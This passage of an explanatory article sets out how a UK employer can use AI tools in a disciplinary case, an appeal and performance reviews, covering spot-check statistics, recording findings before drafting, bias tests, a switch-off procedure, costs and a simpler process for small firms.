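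None of this would reveal a witness whom the summary leaves out. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a display that groups similar source documents and places each sentence of the summary near its evidence. A group with no sentence nearby may cover a subject that the summary ignores. Users judged summaries more accurately with this display than with a plain list of documents. A simpler alternative would be to count how often the summary cites each interview and read the least-cited interviews first. That could catch a witness who is missing entirely, but not one whom the summary cites only for something trivial.

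### How many statements to check

A busy chair might check ten statements in the summary, find them all correct and trust the rest. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, work out how much confidence such a spot check deserves:

chance that the summary is sound = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

Here p is the chance that the summary was sound before anyone checked it, and q is the chance that a faulty summary would pass the check. Suppose the summary has 50 statements, p is 50 per cent, and a faulty summary contains two false statements. A check of ten randomly chosen statements would miss both errors about 64 per cent of the time, which is the value of q. If all ten statements are correct, the chance that the summary is sound rises only from 50 to 61 per cent. Raising it to 90 per cent would take 33 checks with no errors found.

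Longer documents need more checking for the same confidence. Bańka and Chudziak calculate that if a document contains two false statements, 80 per cent confidence requires checking five statements out of ten, but 40 out of 80. They assume that the checker catches every error in the statements they check, which is optimistic.

The insurer should keep each summary short enough for someone to check. A list of 15 linked statements that the investigator checks in full is more useful than three polished pages that the investigator only spot-checks. Any statement that a finding depends on needs checking, however long the summary is.

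### Findings before drafting

The chair should read the interviews and payment records before seeing any summary, and should hear Calder's answer before reaching a view. If the chair plans to use the summary, Calder should receive it with the evidence before the hearing, so she can point out what is missing.

After the hearing, the chair fills in a dated form without the tool. It asks for:

1. each allegation, and whether it is proved
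2. the evidence for and against it
3. Calder's explanation, and why the chair accepts or rejects it
4. the penalties considered, and the reason for the one chosen

In this case the chair finds that Calder did approve the three payments alone. According to the records, eight of her ten colleagues had done the same at least once, and nobody can show that she was trained on the rule. The chair decides on a written warning.

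Recording the findings first is meant to keep a fluent draft from swaying the decision. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists shifted their judgements towards an AI's predictions, and did so more strongly under time pressure. That supports both recording the findings first and giving the chair a free afternoon. But no experiment has tested whether managers who write down their findings stick to them after reading a persuasive letter. The form's value as evidence at a tribunal is more certain.

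The chair gives the model the findings only at this point, and asks for a letter that adds no other reasons. The draft letter includes the claim that Calder "knowingly bypassed financial controls". Nothing on the form shows that she knew the rule, so the chair deletes "knowingly". To check for such mistakes systematically, the chair can number the findings and write the matching number beside each sentence of the letter. A sentence with no number needs a source or must be deleted, and an unused number means that the letter omits a finding. Unlike most checks, this one can detect both additions and omissions, and it is practical because both documents are short. Past tribunal cases show how much damage an extra or missing reason can do, though nobody has measured how many of these errors the numbering would catch.

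A personnel officer would need to save the prompts, the files, the model's drafts and the chair's edits with the case file. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's audit toolkit, also calls for organisations to log each time a person overrides an AI decision and why. Automatic deletion could destroy these records. Howard Kennedy says tribunal claims often take more than 18 months to reach trial, and by then a manager may have no other record of how they used the tool.

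The chair should use a sentence or two of the letter to tell Calder what the software did: "Software transcribed the interviews and drafted this letter from my written findings. I read the evidence and made the decision." Calder may trust the chair a little less, but she will know what to look for if something in the letter is wrong.

### An appeal without the model's draft

Calder appeals, arguing that none of her colleagues received a warning. The appeal manager should not have seen the AI output, since a second person who starts from the same summary may repeat its mistakes. The outcome letter complicates this because it is partly AI output.

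One solution is to give the appeal manager the chair's form, Calder's appeal, the original records and the corrected transcripts, with the recordings available in case of a dispute. They would read the letter last, only to check that it matched the form. They shouldn't use the model until they have reached their own decision. Research on anchoring makes this approach sensible, although there are no trials of it in real appeals. A new manager can still repeat the first manager's mistake without using software, as BT's appeal manager did in Caird's case.

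### The same order for a performance review

For the March review, Innes and Calder should each collect dated examples before anyone starts writing. "On 14 October, reopened a flood claim and found that we had underpaid by £6,000" is more useful to a promotion panel than "strong attention to detail". The tool may search work records for more examples, which Calder can correct. This addresses both vague praise and invented incidents.

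Innes then scores her against written criteria and saves the score. The tool drafts the text from the examples only after the score is saved, and Innes checks the draft against those examples, as the chair checked the letter. If the insurer also uses a scoring system, that system's score should stay out of the prompt.

A safe deployment would require a second manager to review low ratings. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which covers recruitment, found that hiring managers looked carefully at high-scoring applicants and tended to reject low-scoring ones at a glance. If managers did the same in performance reviews, they would give the least attention to employees with low ratings, who have the most to lose.

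Finally, somebody should compare ratings across groups, including people who took leave, before the ratings become final. They should first count the output of people who took leave only for the weeks they worked. If one in ten employees gets a low rating and 40 people took leave, about four of those 40 would be expected to get one. Eight or more would happen by chance only about 4 per cent of the time, so the insurer should re-read those reviews if it finds that many. The same comparison within a single team of ten would show almost nothing because the group is too small.

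### Tests before launch and afterwards

The ICO toolkit says a test plan should state the sampling method, the sample size, the target accuracy and how much error is tolerable. It doesn't supply the numbers. An insurer could begin with these, and adjust them as it learns:

| Test | Size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of closed cases | 60 cases | No error or omission that would change a finding |
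| Reviewers given planted errors | 50 false statements and 50 omissions, in 20 drafts | Reviewers catch 80% of false statements and 60% of omissions |
| Paired files that differ in one protected trait | 200 pairs for each trait | Average gap below 0.1 on a five-point scale |
| Audit of live documents | Blocks of 50 | No more than one serious error that got past the reviewer |

Even if none of the 60 summaries in the first test has a serious error, the insurer can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate of serious errors is below about 5 per cent, so the other checks have to stay. Baker Donelson suggests "parallel tests", in which a person and an AI program do the same task and someone compares the results. These are useful for finding disagreements, but a third person would have to read the file to see which result was right.

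The second test measures whether managers catch errors planted in summaries. The toolkit suggests a similar test, called mystery shopping, in which an organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information to see whether their review is meaningful. The errors should be planted only in training copies, because one planted in a real employee's documents might go uncorrected. In earlier research, clinicians found only about half of omissions even with the source beside them, so many managers may score below the 60 per cent mark. If they do, the insurer can't rely on them to correct a bad summary.

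Training should include faulty drafts from the first day. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people's early experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later, and giving them accurate expectations of its performance may reduce automation bias. Telling managers the error rate from the first test would be an easy way to set those expectations.

In the paired test, the insurer changes only the name, age, disability or leave record in a file, has the tool write a review from each version, and asks people who can't see the trait to grade how favourable each review is. If the grades within a pair typically differ by half a point by chance, 200 pairs give about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true average gap of 0.1 points. Somebody should also read the ten pairs with the biggest gaps, since a small average gap can hide a few very unfair reviews. SCL's *ICO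 consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* reports that the regulator already wants employers to monitor recruitment tools for bias, and there is no obvious reason to hold tools that affect dismissals to a lower standard.

The insurer should stop using the tool for a task if two serious errors get past reviewers in a block of 50 documents. If the true rate of such errors were 1 per cent, this would happen by chance in about 9 per cent of blocks, compared with about 72 per cent if the rate were 5 per cent. One serious error that contributed to a dismissal should also be enough to stop use. If the vendor changes the model, the insurer should suspend use until it has repeated the tests, because the earlier tests were done on a different product.

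Someone needs the authority to switch the tool off, preferably someone other than the person who bought it. The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), likewise calls for ways to deactivate a system that performs badly. The ICO toolkit also calls for a manual process to fall back on, which for the insurer means note-takers and letter templates. The insurer should also re-check the cases decided since the last clean audit and tell any employee whose case was affected.

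### What the checks cost

Full checking could use up all the time that the software saves. Published timings for a checked investigation are hard to find, so the hours below are invented, for a case with six interviews:

| Work | Without a model | With a model and full checks |
|---|---|---|
| Interview records, including witnesses' time | 12 hours | 7.5 hours |
| Timeline and summary | 6 hours | 5 hours |
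| Chair reads the evidence | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Recording the findings | 1 hour | 1.5 hours |
| Outcome letter | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Log and notice to the employee | 0 | 0.5 hours |
| Total | 25 hours | 19.5 hours |

On these figures, the model saves 5.5 hours a case, mostly from transcription. The summary saves one hour, but it is the part most likely to mislead the chair.

The time needed for testing further weakens the case for using the model to write summaries. Suppose the first three tests take 250 hours, including 180 spent re-reading the 60 closed cases. The insurer would need about 46 investigations a year to recover that time. Without summaries, the model would save only 4.5 hours a case, but the insurer could skip the 180 hours of re-reading and would break even at about 16 cases. Different assumptions would change these numbers a lot, but an employer that does its own calculations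 may well find it worth automating transcripts and letters but not summaries of evidence.

Easier drafting may also create more to check. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) warns that filings in American courts may grow so numerous that the total work of checking rises even if each filing has fewer errors. Personnel departments could face the same problem, since both the grievances they receive and the reports they issue may get longer. Acas (2026) consulted on a draft Code that would tell workers that a short, clear explanation is often enough to start a formal grievance, which might help a little.

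The harder problem is that managers can skip the checks without anyone noticing. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still check AI-written briefs because court penalties make skipping the check worse for them than doing it. Innes faces no such penalty for a careless review. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites figures in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI say they check its output and 67 per cent say they do so significantly, but these figures don't measure how many errors they find. The insurer could audit a few of each manager's documents and count the mistakes they missed. It would also have to limit how many drafts each manager reviews in a week.

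Employers may save the most by resolving concerns informally rather than by using software. Acas estimates that formal disciplinary and grievance procedures cost UK employers £2.36 billion a year, and that resolving a concern informally costs a tenth as much. If most of Calder's team was skipping the second signature, a team meeting and a reminder in June would have cost less than any investigation, with or without a model.

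### A lighter version for small employers

A café with twelve staff can't test 60 closed cases, because it hasn't had 60 cases. Employment tribunals already take an employer's size and resources into account, and the draft Acas Code acknowledges that small firms may not manage every step. A small employer can replace most of the testing by using the model for less:

1. Talk to the employee and read the evidence without the model.
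2. Write the decision and the reasons on one page.
3. Use a business account to improve the wording, with names and health details removed.
4. Compare every sentence of the result with the page.
5. Save the page, the prompt and the draft, and tell the employee that AI helped with the wording.
6. Offer an appeal to someone who wasn't involved, such as a co-owner or an outside consultant, and give them the page instead of the draft.

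These steps take perhaps half an hour longer than having a chatbot write the letter from scratch. A firm with one or two cases a year loses little by not using the model for transcripts and summaries. The steps fit Acas's general advice, reported in HRreview's *More than one in three employers expect AI to boost productivity*, to check AI-generated content for accuracy, disclose its use where appropriate and be careful with personal data in public tools.

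Small employers are also the most likely to ask a chatbot what the law requires, since they have no personnel department. Acas warns that AI tools may not be trained on UK employment law, and suggests checking their answers against Acas's own advice or the government's website, or calling its helpline. Mr Wu, the owner in Geelong, might have avoided his unfair dismissal case if he had made a similar call in Australia.
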